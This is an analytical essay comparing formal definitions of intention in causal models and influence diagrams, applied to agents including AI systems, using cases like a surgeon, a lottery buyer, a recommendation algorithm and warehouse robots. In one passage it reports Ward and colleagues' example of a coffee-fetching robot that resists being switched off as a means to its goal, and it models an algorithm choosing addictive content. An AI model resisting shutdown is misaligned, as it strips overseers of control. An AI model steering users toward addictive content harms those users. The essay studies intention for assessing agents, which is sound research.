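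The 2018 definition has the opposite problem. It allows only the best result to be intended, no matter how unlikely that result is or how likely the others are. Under this definition, the attacker intends to kill his rival but not to injure him, and if he does injure him, he could truthfully deny intending to.

Ashton proposes a definition of his own, which he bases on the law. An agent directly intends a result of its action if four conditions hold:

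1. The agent could have acted differently.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. It could foresee that the action might cause the result.
4. It aims at or desires the result, or some alternative action would, by its own estimate, have been less likely to cause it.

This gives a natural answer for the surgeon. Not operating would make both the cure and the remission less likely, so she intends both, whatever the disutility. She doesn't intend death, because it is certain if she doesn't operate and so no alternative makes it less likely. The attacker likewise intends both the death and the injury.

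The second half of the fourth condition also covers foreseen side effects. Leaving the garage alone would have made the destruction of Alice's car less likely, so under this definition Bob directly intends to destroy it. The owner who bombs his plane for the insurance likewise directly intends the passengers' deaths, because not planting the bomb would have made them less likely. Ashton wants to classify these side effects as obliquely intended, but his definition of direct intention already includes them. Keeping only the first half of the condition would exclude them, but the definition would no longer explain intention, because "aims at" is close to what it is meant to define.

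The repair from the previous section does better. It uses the guarantee test to decide which variables the agent was trying to affect, and then accepts any improvement the agent thought possible. Under this definition, the attacker intentionally causes his rival's death or injury, whichever occurs. The probability of a result can still affect whether the agent acts and whether a variable as a whole passes the test. But the definition never excludes a good value of that variable for being unlikely.

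### Intending to win and hoping to win

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner worry instead that their definition may be too broad when an action's results are uncertain. They think it captures important aspects of how people use the word "intends", at least when the results are certain or nearly so. Otherwise, people often say "hopes". For example, they would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 hopes to win it, not that he intends to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it just as strange to say that a doctor intends to cure a cancer patient if the chance of complete remission is only 30%.

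The definitions conflict with this usage. An unusually generous lottery might sell tickets for $1.20, each with one chance in 10,000,000 of winning $5,000,000 and one in 20,000 of winning $20,000. If the buyer values only money, and values every dollar equally, a ticket is worth $0.50 + $1.00 − $1.20 = $0.30 to him after its price. By the 2018 definition, he intends to win the $5,000,000 and not the $20,000. By Definition 6, either prize is enough alone, since each adds more than $0.30 to the ticket's value. If he wins, he therefore intentionally caused himself to win, which sounds even stranger than saying he intended to win.

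Requiring intended results to have a minimum probability would exclude unlikely results that an agent merely hopes for, but it would conflict with Ashton's requirement. With a minimum of one half, the surgeon would intend the remission and merely hope for the cure, but the distant assassin would also merely hope to kill. Whether a result meets the minimum would also depend on how finely we describe it. If we divide the remission into six lengths with a probability of 0.1 each, none of them reaches one half, so the surgeon would not intend any of them.

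It seems better to leave likelihood out of the definition and record it separately. The definitions are about the intention with which someone acts, and the lottery example sounds much less strange in those terms. The buyer bought the ticket *in order to* win, even if we wouldn't say that he *intends* to win. Saying that he "hopes" to win implies that the chance is small or that the result is out of his hands, but people can act to bring about a result even when both are true. Ashton even uses the lottery to make nearly the opposite point, that it would be strange to say someone intends to win without buying a ticket. This suggests that he has no objection to saying it of someone who has bought one.

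Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also suggest that, if we think in terms of hopes, we might count all reasonably good outcomes, not just the best. The ticket buyer might be happy with any prize above $10,000, and the doctor with a ten-year remission. This would remove the most implausible feature of their definition, but they don't specify what makes an outcome reasonably good.

We could count a result as reasonably good if the agent would have acted had that result been certain. The surgeon's operation would be worth 9 if a cure were certain, 7 if remission were certain, and −1 if death were certain, so she intends the cure and the remission. This test gives the wrong answer when an agent has other reasons to act. Alice gives to charity for three benefits worth 4 each, one of which is helping people, at a disutility of 5. If there were a small chance that the charity would waste her donation,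 she would still give even if the waste were certain, because giving would be worth 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. Wasting the money would therefore count as a reasonably good result, and Alice would count as intending it.

A safer rule compares each result with what would have happened under the alternative. A wasted donation helps nobody, and neither does keeping the money, so the waste isn't an improvement and Alice doesn't intend it. Without the operation the patient would die. The cure and the remission are both better than that, so the surgeon intends both. In these cases, replacing the "best value" clause with this rule gives the same answers as the repair to Definition 6, which uses the settings instead of the values.

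The rule still counts more outcomes as intended than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples suggest. If the lottery also had a $5 prize, the buyer would count as intending to win that too, because it is better than nothing, even though he would be happy only with $10,000 or more. We can't derive this higher threshold from his utilities, which measure how much he values each prize but not how much he must win to be happy. A model that uses the threshold has to include it as a separate fact about the agent.

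### When the patient dies

If the patient dies, the 2018 definition still implies that the surgeon intended to cure him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this notion *prospective*, because it depends only on what the agent believed and wanted before acting. Definition 6 does not cover prospective intention, since it applies only to the value a variable takes in a particular setting.

Ashton requires that intent not depend on success, because the result is still in the future when an agent acts. The English law of attempts likewise requires only an act that is more than merely preparatory, done with intent to commit the offence.

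Ward and colleagues say they meet this requirement "because intent depends on the agent's subjective model rather than reality". This reason is not enough, because a verdict can depend wholly on the agent's model and still depend on which setting in that model turns out to be actual. Under their definition, a surgeon whose model is entirely correct intentionally causes a remission in the setting where the operation brings one, but intentionally causes nothing about the patient's fate in the setting where he dies. Her beliefs, utilities and policy are the same in both settings, and only her success differs.

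The reason does cover failure due to a false belief. If the bomber to whom the police sold a dud is certain that it will work, his model contains only settings in which the bomb explodes and kills its victims. Within that model he intentionally causes their deaths, even though nobody dies. A second bomber might have a real bomb and correctly believe that it has one chance in a hundred of failing. If it fails, his model includes the actual setting, and in that setting he didn't intentionally cause any deaths. It would be absurd to judge him less harshly than the first bomber because he knew that his bomb might fail.

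Ward and colleagues' informal discussion doesn't have this problem. They describe a robotic surgeon whose patient dies after an operation with a low chance of success, and they say that the robot intended to save the patient. That is surely right, but we can't express it by applying "intentionally causes" only to the setting in which the patient died.

We can repair this by saying that an agent *intends* a result if it intentionally causes that result in at least one setting that has positive probability in its own model. The surgeon then intends the remission, or both good results if we also adopt the repair for settings, whatever happens to the patient. Both bombers intend to kill, and so does the assassin who misses. The conclusion of Ward and colleagues' Proposition 9 already has this form.

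This version also satisfies Ashton's requirement of *temporal consistency*, which is not among the seven requirements listed in Ward and colleagues' appendix. Under this requirement, we should later call a result intended only if the agent intended it when acting. If we look across the settings the surgeon considered possible, we can tell before she operates whether she is trying to bring about a ten-year remission. If we looked only at the actual setting, we might have to wait years to find out.

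We would still need the narrower relation for questions about what an agent did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by the agent's mental state, but also considered what the act caused when judging whether to punish the agent. A court trying the second bomber for attempted murder needs to know what he intended. If the bomb had gone off and the charge were murder, the court would also need to know whether he intentionally caused the deaths.

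## Results settled partly by luck or by other agents

Luck decided how well the surgeon's operation worked. It can also decide results that the agent's action doesn't affect, and the agent may like one of these best. Ward and colleagues object that, under the 2018 definition, an agent can intend such a result even if it knows it can't influence the result.

### The sleeping viewer

One example from the literature is a recommendation algorithm whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app open. Suppose this happens with probability 0.1, and the app then plays all night whatever the algorithm chose, which is worth 5 to the algorithm. If the user stays awake, he watches addictive content, which is worth 1, and ignores dull content, which is worth 0. Addictive content has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and dull content 0.5, so the algorithm shows addictive content.

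Let a single variable, the viewing, have three values: all-night play, ordinary watching and nothing.

| What we fix as addictive content would leave it | Dull content is worth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The viewing, only where the user falls asleep | 0.5 |
| The viewing, only where he stays awake | 1.4 |
| The viewing, in both settings | 1.4 |

Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends to affect the viewing, because fixing the viewing in both settings makes dull content just as good. The best value is all-night play, since forcing it gives 5 and forcing ordinary watching gives 1. The algorithm therefore intends to bring about all-night play, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend ordinary watching, the only thing its choice affects. Under Definition 6, the waking setting alone is enough, so the algorithm intentionally causes the user to watch when he is awake and causes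 nothing intentionally when he is asleep.

Definition 6 is clearly right here. The 2018 verdict depends on how much the algorithm gains from an event outside its control. If all-night play were worth only 0.9, ordinary watching would be the best outcome, and under the 2018 definition the algorithm would intend that instead, although its reason for preferring addictive content would be the same.

The measure of blame in the 2018 paper avoids this mistake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge an agent's blame for a result by how much more likely the action made it than an alternative would have, and they reduce the blame if the alternative was burdensome. All-night play has probability 0.1 whatever the algorithm shows, so the algorithm gets no blame for it. They accept that someone can intend a result without being to blame for it, for instance if another person would have brought it about anyway.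 But in that case the agent does bring the result about, whereas the algorithm never puts anyone to sleep.

A defender of the 2018 definition could say that the model is at fault. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner stress that intention depends on the choice of variables, and this model puts two very different things into one variable. Suppose we separate them, so that *S* = 1 if the user falls asleep and *W* = 1 if he watches while awake:

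*W* = *D* × (1 − *S*)

*U* = 5 × *S* + *W*

Here *D* = 1 if the algorithm shows addictive content. Fixing *S* leaves the payoff from dull content at 0.5, and fixing *W* raises it to 1.4. So the algorithm intends to affect only *W*, and the better value of *W* is 1. Both definitions now imply that the algorithm shows addictive content to get a waking user to watch.

The objection depends on which values the viewing variable can take. In Ward and colleagues' formal model, it has only two, *watch* and *not watch*. An app left running all night would presumably count as *watch*, so the 2018 definition would imply only that the algorithm intends the user to watch. To get their verdict, we have to give all-night play its own value but keep it in the same variable as ordinary watching. We also have to compare addictive content with an alternative like dull content. Their algorithm can show each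 user the comedy or drama he prefers, which he watches just as much. Addictive content has no advantage over that policy, so the algorithm would have no intended outcome under either definition.

So the reply succeeds, but it relies heavily on the modeller, who has to know which part of a result the agent can influence before choosing the variables. Under Definition 6, this can be determined from the settings. The same is true of the rule suggested for the surgeon, under which a result counts only if it improves on what would have happened under the alternative. If the user is asleep, dull content would also play all night, so there is no improvement.

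### Two drugs with the same success rates

Choosing between the definitions is harder when the agent's options succeed in different settings. Suppose a doctor can prescribe a cheap drug that cures 20% of patients or an expensive one that cures 50%. She values a cure at 10 and the money saved by the cheap drug at 3.5. The cheap drug has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 3.5 = 5.5 and the expensive one 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she prescribes the cheap one.

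These rates leave open how far the two groups of patients overlap. Here are two possibilities:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cheap drug would cure the patient | 10% | 0% |
| Either drug would | 10% | 20% |
| Only the dear drug would | 40% | 30% |
| Neither would | 40% | 50% |

Under the 2018 definition, the overlap makes no difference. If we hold the saving fixed, the expensive drug is worth 8.5. If we instead hold the patient's outcome fixed at what it would be with the cheap drug, the expensive drug is worth only 2. The doctor therefore intends to save money and doesn't intend to affect whether the patient recovers.

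Definition 6 gives the same answer for the second model. No patient in that model needs the cheap drug in particular, so the expensive drug never becomes better when we fix a patient's outcome to what it would be under the cheap drug. But in the first model, we can fix the cure only for the 10% of patients for whom the expensive drug would fail. The expensive drug is then worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 6, which is more than 5.5. If the doctor's patient turns out to be one of these patients, she intentionally caused the cure as well as the saving.

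A trial that measured only success rates would find 20% and 50% in both models, and couldn't show what the other drug would have done for the same patient. Hammond and colleagues explain the general problem using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. A trial can answer second-level questions, about what an action would bring about. To answer third-level questions, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we need to know the deterministic relationships underneath the probabilities. Researchers might find these by discovering, say, a subtype of the disease that only the cheap drug treats. But a doctor who knows just the two rates may have no opinion about the overlap. The share of patients whom only the cheap drug would cure could be anything from 0 to 20%, and we can't apply Definition 6 without a model that specifies it. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test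 has the same problem, because an observer has to know which patients to guarantee a cure for.

By contrast, the 2018 measure of blame uses only the rates. The cheap drug raises the probability of failure by 0.3 in both models, so the doctor's blame for an unsuccessful treatment starts at 0.3, and the cost of the expensive drug then reduces it.

A good defence of Definition 6 is that the cures in the first model affected the doctor's choice. If the cheap drug didn't work for the 10% of patients whom only it can cure, it would be worth 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, and she would have prescribed the expensive one. The second model has no such patients. If 10% of the patients whom either drug would cure were instead incurable, the cheap drug would fall to 4.5 and the expensive one to 4, so she would still prescribe the cheap one. A doctor who believed the first model might well say that the cheap drug saves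 money and also works for some people the other drug can't help.

But the cheap drug also fails to cure the 40% of patients whom only the expensive drug would cure. It makes her patient's chances much worse, so she did not choose it to improve them. The same problem arose in the case of the student whose evening shift made her less likely to pass her exam.

Whether the definitions disagree depends on whether we treat recovery as one result or several. Suppose the 10% have a known subtype, and the model has one variable for the recovery of a patient with the subtype and another for the recovery of anyone else. If we fix the first variable at the value it would have under the cheap drug, the expensive drug is worth 6. The 2018 definition then also implies that the doctor intends to cure patients with the subtype.

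We could do this with any model by replacing each variable with one copy per setting, where each copy matters only in its own setting. Fixing one copy is then the same as fixing the original variable only in that copy's setting, and the 2018 test for intending to affect a variable becomes Definition 6. In effect, Ward and colleagues divide results as finely as the settings allow, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the division to the modeller.

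Here it seems better to leave the choice of variables to the modeller, who can follow the distinctions the doctor draws. If she knows about the subtype and it influenced her, it should have its own variable. If she has never heard of it, she can't have prescribed the drug for its sake, whatever the true overlap is.

### A pill that protects the sleep it threatens

The next case involves no chance, and the two definitions agree on it, but both seem wrong. Someone considers taking a pill that will make her alert, which is worth 10 to her. Alertness alone would disturb her sleep that night, but the pill also contains a slow-acting sedative that prevents this. Undisturbed sleep is worth another 10, and the pill costs 1. If she takes it, she gets 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. If she doesn't, she sleeps well anyway and gets 10.

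Her sleep is undisturbed with or without the pill. It seems natural to say that she takes the pill to be alert, and that sleeping well is no part of her reason for taking it. To apply the definitions, write *A* for alertness, *S* for the sedative and *N* for undisturbed sleep:

*A* = *D*

*S* = *D*

*N* = 1 − *A* × (1 − *S*)

*U* = 10 × *A* + 10 × *N* − *D*

The third equation means that her sleep is disturbed only if she is alert and has no sedative.

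| What we fix as the pill would leave it | Not taking the pill is worth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Undisturbed sleep | 10 |
| The sedative | 10 |
| Alertness | 10 |
| Alertness and the sedative | 20 |
| Alertness and undisturbed sleep | 20 |

The problem arises in the row for alertness. If we make her alert without the pill, she gains 10 from being alert but loses 10 because no sedative protects her sleep. We have to fix something else as well, and fixing undisturbed sleep is enough. Alertness and undisturbed sleep together form a minimal set, so under the 2018 definition she intends to affect her sleep. Only one value is possible, so she also intends to bring about undisturbed sleep. There is only one setting, so under Definition 6 she intentionally causes it too.

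This contradicts Corollary 8, under which nobody intentionally causes an outcome that every policy would have produced. The model meets the corollary's assumptions, so the proof must contain an error. Ward and colleagues derive the corollary from Theorem 7 by arguing that a decision can't be an actual cause of an outcome that no other decision would have changed.

But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of actual causation can count an action as a cause even when it made no difference to the outcome, because it lets us hold other variables at their actual values. They allow this so that a girl who breaks a bottle with a rock still counts as the cause when a boy would have broken it if she hadn't. In the pill case, if we hold alertness at its actual value and suppose that she doesn't take the pill, she has no sedative and her sleep is disturbed. Taking the pill is therefore an actual cause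 of her undisturbed sleep, even though it made no difference to how she slept.

Theorem 7 still holds, but its proof holds no other variables fixed. We can correct the proof by holding fixed the other members of the minimal set in the settings where the minimal choice fixes them. The rest of the argument then works, and the outcome differs under the alternative, as actual causation requires.

Corollary 8 is true only if we add the condition that fixing the other members of the set can't affect the outcome in question. The sleeping viewer and Bob's lightning nights meet this condition, because fixing other outcomes doesn't change the all-night play or the payment.

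Someone might defend the original verdict by pointing out that the woman wouldn't take the pill without the sedative, which is there to protect her sleep. This is a good reason to say that she intends to take the sedative, which both definitions imply. It also explains why she might choose this pill over a plain stimulant at the same price. If the stimulant is the alternative, guaranteeing undisturbed sleep raises the stimulant's value from 9 to 19, which equals the value of the pill, so sleep is a reason for her choice. But in that case the two options differ in how well she sleeps. If the only alternative is taking nothing, the sedative merely keeps the pill from disturbing sleep she would have had anyway.

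A prevention test gives the more natural answer. If her sleep will be disturbed whatever she does, the pill is worth 9 and taking nothing is worth 0, so she still takes it. If the pill can't make her alert, it is worth 9 and taking nothing is worth 10, so she doesn't take it. The figures are the same if the sedative can't work, because she would then be alert but lose the night's sleep. Alertness and the sedative therefore count as intended, and undisturbed sleep doesn't. The guarantee and prevention tests disagree here even though the utilities are a simple sum, because one outcome depends on the others.

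The repair suggested for the surgeon doesn't solve this problem. It counts a value as intended if fixing it makes the alternative better. If we fix outcomes one at a time, alertness doesn't pass this test, since the gain and the lost sleep cancel out. If we fix each outcome together with the rest of its minimal set, undisturbed sleep passes again. It works better to add the condition that an outcome can count as intended only if it would have been different under the alternative. We should apply this condition only to the outcome in question, not to the rest of the minimal set. Alertness then still counts as intended, even in a model that leaves out the sedative and where alertness passes only together with undisturbed sleep.

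### Another agent's utility

Other agents, unlike luck, might react to what an agent is planning. The 2018 and 2024 papers mostly represent other people as ordinary variables, with equations that stay the same when the agent acts differently. Hammond and colleagues' version of the 2018 definition instead lets other people choose their own policies.

Their example has two robots in a warehouse. The first can move quickly, which breaks an item with probability 1/3. The second sees whether the first moves quickly and can respond by patrolling, which obstructs the first. In the equilibrium they consider, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols. They conclude that the second robot doesn't intend to obstruct the first, in the sense of leaving it with a utility of 0, because the minimal set contains only the second robot's own utility.

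The conclusion follows, but we learn very little about the robot from it. Fixing an agent's own utility makes every alternative exactly as good as what it did, so that utility passes the test whenever the agent has a single utility variable and strictly prefers what it did. Utility variables in these models don't affect anything else, so fixing the first robot's utility can't change what the second robot wants to do, and the first robot's utility could never be in a minimal set for the second.

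The same would be true if the second robot patrolled out of spite. To represent spite, we need a separate variable for the obstruction, which both robots' utilities depend on. Suppose the second robot gains 3 units of utility if the first is obstructed and loses 1 by patrolling. Patrolling then gives it 2 and staying put gives it 0, but staying put would give it 3 if the first robot were obstructed anyway. The second robot therefore intends the obstruction, although the first robot's utility variable still fails the test.

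### Whether the others keep their policies

When we suppose that an agent had acted differently, we have to decide whether the other agents would have kept the same policies. Even with its policy fixed, the second robot would have stayed put if the first hadn't moved quickly. But the other agents might have adopted different policies.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between interventions made after all agents have chosen their policies and interventions that the agents know about in advance and can adapt to. In their model of the British home insurance market, firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. A regulator then bans firms from charging the two groups different prices. The firms know about the ban before they set their prices, so one charges everyone £288 and the other £250, and customers' average gain from being insured falls from £52 to £23.12. We would miss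 this effect if we assumed the firms carried on as before.

Their definition of intention keeps everyone's policies fixed, though they suggest interventions known in advance as a possible extension. Sahbane and colleagues also keep the other player's policy fixed in their war game, where a defender who always holds its ground is usually strong and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. The defender's four policies compare as follows:

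| Defender's policy | Attacker keeps its policy | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Hold if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Retreat if strong, hold if weak | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Letting the attacker adapt greatly changes the value of the last two policies. For example, an attacker who knows that every defender retreats learns nothing from a retreat and doesn't attack, since 90% of defenders are strong. But always holding is best in both columns, and the honest policy in the second row is worth the same in both. So the verdict that the defender holds in order to prevent an attack doesn't depend on whether the attacker can adapt.

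In another game from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and knows which. He decides whether to go to university, and a firm sees his decision and decides whether to hire him. Getting the job raises his utility by 5, and going to university lowers it by 1 if he is hard-working and by 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard-working one away.

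In one equilibrium of this game, the worker always goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Going is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 to him on average, and not going is worth 0. If he were sure to get the job anyway, not going would be worth 5, so he goes to university to get the job.

Now suppose the firm can adapt. If it knew that workers never went to university, it would learn nothing from the lack of a degree. It would hire everyone, because that would bring it 0.5 on average, while hiring no one would bring it −0.5. Not going to university would then be worth 5 to the worker even with nothing guaranteed. The empty set would pass the test, which implies that he didn't go to university for the job or for anything else.

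When we test what an agent intends, we should keep the other agents' policies fixed, or more exactly, use the policies the agent expects them to follow. For example, a worker might go to university because a firm hires only graduates. He can't change the firm's rule by staying at home, so what the firm would do if he could change it has no bearing on his reasons.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a group of fishermen whose stocks will collapse if more than a couple of them overfish. If each is nearly certain that the others will overfish, his own catch makes little difference, so he gets little blame. They find it disconcerting that each of *N* fishermen could get much less than 1/*N* of the blame for a collapse they caused together, and they suggest also judging the group as a single agent that could have limited its catch. However the blame is assigned, each man was trying to get his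 catch, and the collapse was a side effect.

### Guarantees that others could find out about

The other agents might also react to the guarantee itself. Suppose a shopkeeper pays 3 for a uniformed guard because burglars, who avoid any shop where they see a uniform, would otherwise cost her 10. If a uniform were guaranteed to be visible even without a guard, and the burglars still avoided uniforms, she would lose nothing by not hiring a guard, so she intends the uniform to be visible. But burglars who knew about the guarantee would realise there was no guard and break in. Not hiring a guard would again cost her 10, and the uniform would no longer pass the test.

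Here too, it seems better to keep the policies fixed. The shopkeeper relies on burglars to see the uniform and stay away, and we want to know whether she hired the guard for that effect. If the burglars know about the guarantee, we are instead testing whether the uniform would still work if it were a bluff.

The distinction often doesn't matter, because the nested counterfactual fixes an outcome at the values the agent's actual policy would give it. If the other agents see only that outcome, they see what they would have seen anyway, and their old policy remains a best response as long as nothing else the agent does affects how well their choices turn out. The burglar case doesn't meet this last condition, because the burglars care whether there is really a guard.

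Some agents expect others to learn from their behaviour. Sahbane and colleagues justify their fixed attacker on the grounds that the defender rarely has a chance to gain by deception, so the attacker does best to keep trusting the signal. If 60% of defenders were weak, this justification would fail. Against an attacker who still attacked only after a retreat, always holding its ground would be worth 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 to the defender, and the honest policy 1.8. But an attacker who knew that every defender held its ground would attack them all, and always holding would then be worth only 0.4.

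A defender who expects the attacker to work this out has a different model from one who doesn't, and the equations should reflect the difference. Hammond and colleagues' method can do this by adding a variable for each agent's policy and showing which policies depend on which others. The defender can then affect the attacker's policy. If weak defenders retreat so that attackers will keep trusting those who hold their ground, that trust can pass the guarantee test like any other outcome.

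## Several reasons, means and ends, and the choice of alternatives

The definitions can misidentify what an agent intends even when the agent knows exactly what an action will bring about. This can happen when the agent has several reasons for the action, values one result partly as a means to another, or has many alternatives to choose from.

### More reasons than the agent needs

In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. In one version, Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. In another, each death is worth 50. Going to jail has a disutility of 200. If Louis has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected disutility from jail is 10, so planting the bomb is worth 90 in both versions. Not planting it is worth 0.

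The first version works like the garage fire. If we guarantee Rufus's death, not planting is worth 100, so Louis intends that death and Sibella's is a side effect. The second version is harder:

| | Planting | Not planting |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 90 | 0 |
| Rufus's death guaranteed | 90 | 50 |
| Both deaths guaranteed | 90 | 100 |
| Rufus's death prevented | 40 | 0 |
| Both deaths prevented | −10 | 0 |

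The figures for Sibella alone are the same as for Rufus. If we test one death at a time, Louis still plants the bomb, so he seems to intend neither. If we test sets of deaths, the two together pass the test but neither passes alone, so he intends both.

One-at-a-time tests fail here only because Louis has more reason to plant than he needs. If his chance of being caught were 30%, planting would be worth 40. Guaranteeing one death would make not planting worth 50, and preventing one would make planting worth −10, so each death, tested alone, would pass either test. It would be perverse to conclude that Louis intends the deaths when the risk nearly deters him but not when he has more reason to plant.

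As in the garage fire, it makes no difference whether we guarantee outcomes or prevent them. The same is true for sets of any size whenever doing nothing is the only alternative, utilities add up and no outcome affects another. To see why, let an outcome's *gain* be its expected utility if the agent acts minus its expected utility if the agent does nothing. Let *inside* be the total gain of the outcomes in the set we are testing, *outside* the total gain of all other outcomes, and *c* the disutility of acting. The expected utility of acting then exceeds that of doing nothing by *inside* + *outside* − *c*.

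- If we guarantee the set, doing nothing improves by *inside*. It becomes at least as good as acting if *inside* ≥ *inside* + *outside* − *c*, which simplifies to *outside* ≤ *c*.
- If we prevent the set, by giving its outcomes the values that doing nothing would have given them, acting is better by only *outside* − *c*. Doing nothing becomes at least as good if *outside* ≤ *c*.

The same sets therefore pass both tests if we treat ties the same way, and the same sets are minimal. For Louis, a set containing one death leaves a gain of 50 outside it, which is more than 10, and a set containing both deaths leaves no gain outside it.

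Because the formula uses minimal sets, it also implies, somewhat oddly, that adding one benefit can turn others from side effects into aims. Suppose the explosion would bring Louis two small pleasures worth 4 each, such as wrecking a restaurant he dislikes and getting him out of a dinner there. The set containing just the two deaths leaves a gain of 8 outside it and still passes, so the pleasures are welcome side effects. If we add a third pleasure worth 4, the deaths leave 12 outside and no longer pass. Adding any one of the pleasures to the deaths makes a set that passes, so Louis now intends all three. We can defend this result on the grounds that the three pleasures, worth 12 together, would have justified the bomb without any deaths, but it is still strange that the third pleasure changes the status of the other two.

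Ashton's one-at-a-time test fails for a bomber with two insurance policies, and he suggests two repairs. One is to use sets, as in the 2018 definition, and the other is to group events that have the same causes and utilities of the same sign, so that the two payouts become one event. Grouping gives the right answer for the payouts but the wrong one for Bob if he is mildly pleased to see Alice's car burn. The payment and the destruction of the car both result from the fire, and he values both, so we would have to group them and conclude that he intends to destroy the car.

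### Goals that either of two results would meet

The two tests give different results if the value of one death depends on whether the other occurs. Suppose Louis gets an inheritance worth 100 if at least one of his victims dies, and a second death adds nothing. If we guarantee Rufus's death, not planting is worth 100 and planting is worth 90, so his death passes the guarantee test. If we prevent his death, planting still kills Sibella and is still worth 90, so his death fails the prevention test.

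The results reverse if Louis inherits only when both die. Guaranteeing Rufus's death then does nothing for Louis unless he plants the bomb, so the death fails the guarantee test. Preventing the death makes planting worth −10, so the death passes the prevention test.

Applying the two tests to sets of outcomes removes their disagreement in both cases, because each test then implies that Louis intends both deaths. When one death is enough, each death is a minimal set under the guarantee test, and the pair is the minimal set under the prevention test. When he needs both, it is the other way around.

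Considering sets of outcomes doesn't always make the tests agree. Suppose Rufus's death alone is worth 95, Sibella's alone is worth 20, and both together are worth 100. Planting is again worth 90. Under the guarantee test, Louis intends only Rufus's death, because it passes alone and Sibella's belongs to no minimal set. But if we prevent Rufus's death, planting is worth 10 and Louis still does it. We have to prevent both deaths to stop him, so he intends both under the prevention test. Sibella's death would make the bomb worth planting if Rufus survived, but guaranteeing her death wouldn't make the bomb unnecessary. A prosecutor would probably prefer the prevention test's answer, though it isn't obvious that Louis planted the bomb in order to kill Sibella.

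In other cases, the agent expects only one of the results to happen. Andrew Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* discusses an example from Ben Bronner and Simon Goldstein in which Millie posts a bomb to the Smiths' house, intending to kill either Mr or Ms Smith. Mr Smith opens it and dies. Suppose each was equally likely to open it, a death is worth 100 to Millie, and posting has a disutility of 10. Posting is then worth 90. If we fix only one Smith's fate as the bomb would leave it, not posting is worth 50. If we fix both, not posting is worth 100, which is more than posting, so the two deaths again form a minimal set.

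Under the 2018 definition, Millie therefore intends to bring about Mr Smith's death and intends to bring about Ms Smith's, although she knows the bomb will kill only one of them. Definition 6 avoids this by considering each setting separately. When Mr Smith opens the parcel, she intentionally causes his death but not Ms Smith's.

Michael Bratman used a similar case to argue that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that hitting the target in either game shuts down the other. He intentionally hits one. But if he had intended to hit that target, he would also have intended to hit the other. Intending both would be irrational, because he knows he can't hit both. This is a problem if "intends" expresses a commitment to a plan, but less of one for the intention with which someone acts, because the man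 can play each game in order to win while knowing that he will win at most one.

### When the agent also values the means

All the definitions handle means well if the agent doesn't value them for their own sake. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to get the beans, operate the machine and resist attempts to switch it off in order to fetch coffee. They argue that it intends every step because it could skip any step that was guaranteed. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each step has a disutility of 1, so the whole plan is worth 7. If we guarantee the beans, the policy of taking only the other two steps is worth 8. Even if the only alternative is doing nothing, the three steps form a minimal set, because guaranteeing all of them brings the coffee and guaranteeing fewer doesn't.

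Problems arise when the means has value of its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with an example in which a student can study for an exam. Studying has a disutility of 1, but it brings good grades, which have a utility of 10, and good grades bring a job, which also has a utility of 10. The net utility of studying is 19, and it seems clear that she studies for both the grades and the job.

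| What we fix as studying would leave it | Not studying is worth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The job | 10 |
| Good grades | 20 |
| Good grades and the job | 20 |

Good grades pass on their own because they lead to the job. The job fails on its own, and the set containing both isn't minimal. A prevention test gives the same answer, since studying is still worth 9 without the job but −1 without good grades. So if grades and the job are the only variables we can test, all the definitions imply that she doesn't intend to get the job.

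The job is excluded from what she intends only because she gets it through her grades. If employers rewarded studying regardless of her grades, guaranteeing good grades alone would make not studying worth 10, and guaranteeing both would make it worth 20. The pair would then be minimal and she would intend both, even though the rewards are the same.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades, and moving the value of the grades to that variable. We can then guarantee the accomplishment and the job without guaranteeing the grades. The accomplishment and the job are worth 10 each and 20 together, so they form a minimal set. She now intends the grades, the accomplishment and the job.

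But this requires her to value the grades almost entirely for the accomplishment and the job they bring. Suppose the grades themselves are worth 5 to her and the accomplishment another 5. If the accomplishment and the job are guaranteed, not studying is worth only 15, which is less than the 19 she gets from studying. Any set that includes the grades passes without the job, so again she doesn't count as intending to get the job. With these numbers, the remedy works only if the grades themselves are worth 1 or less, because studying has a disutility of 1.

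An influence diagram works better because it has separate utility nodes, and Ward and colleagues' Definition 6 doesn't exclude them from the sets we test. If grades and the job each have a utility node, we can guarantee the job together with the *utility* of good grades. The two are worth 10 each and 20 together, so the job belongs to a minimal set whether or not the student cares about accomplishment. The same pair is minimal if we prevent sets of nodes instead of guaranteeing them. But if we put all her utility into a single node, that node passes the test by itself, and the job is again left out of the minimal set. It therefore makes sense to give each thing the agent values separately its own utility node.

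### Hitting and killing on the looped track

On the looped track, the trolley will kill the five people unless it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use three variables: whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before it reaches the five. Hitting the man both kills him and stops the trolley. If saving the five is worth 5 and the man's death is worth −1, pulling the lever is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 0.

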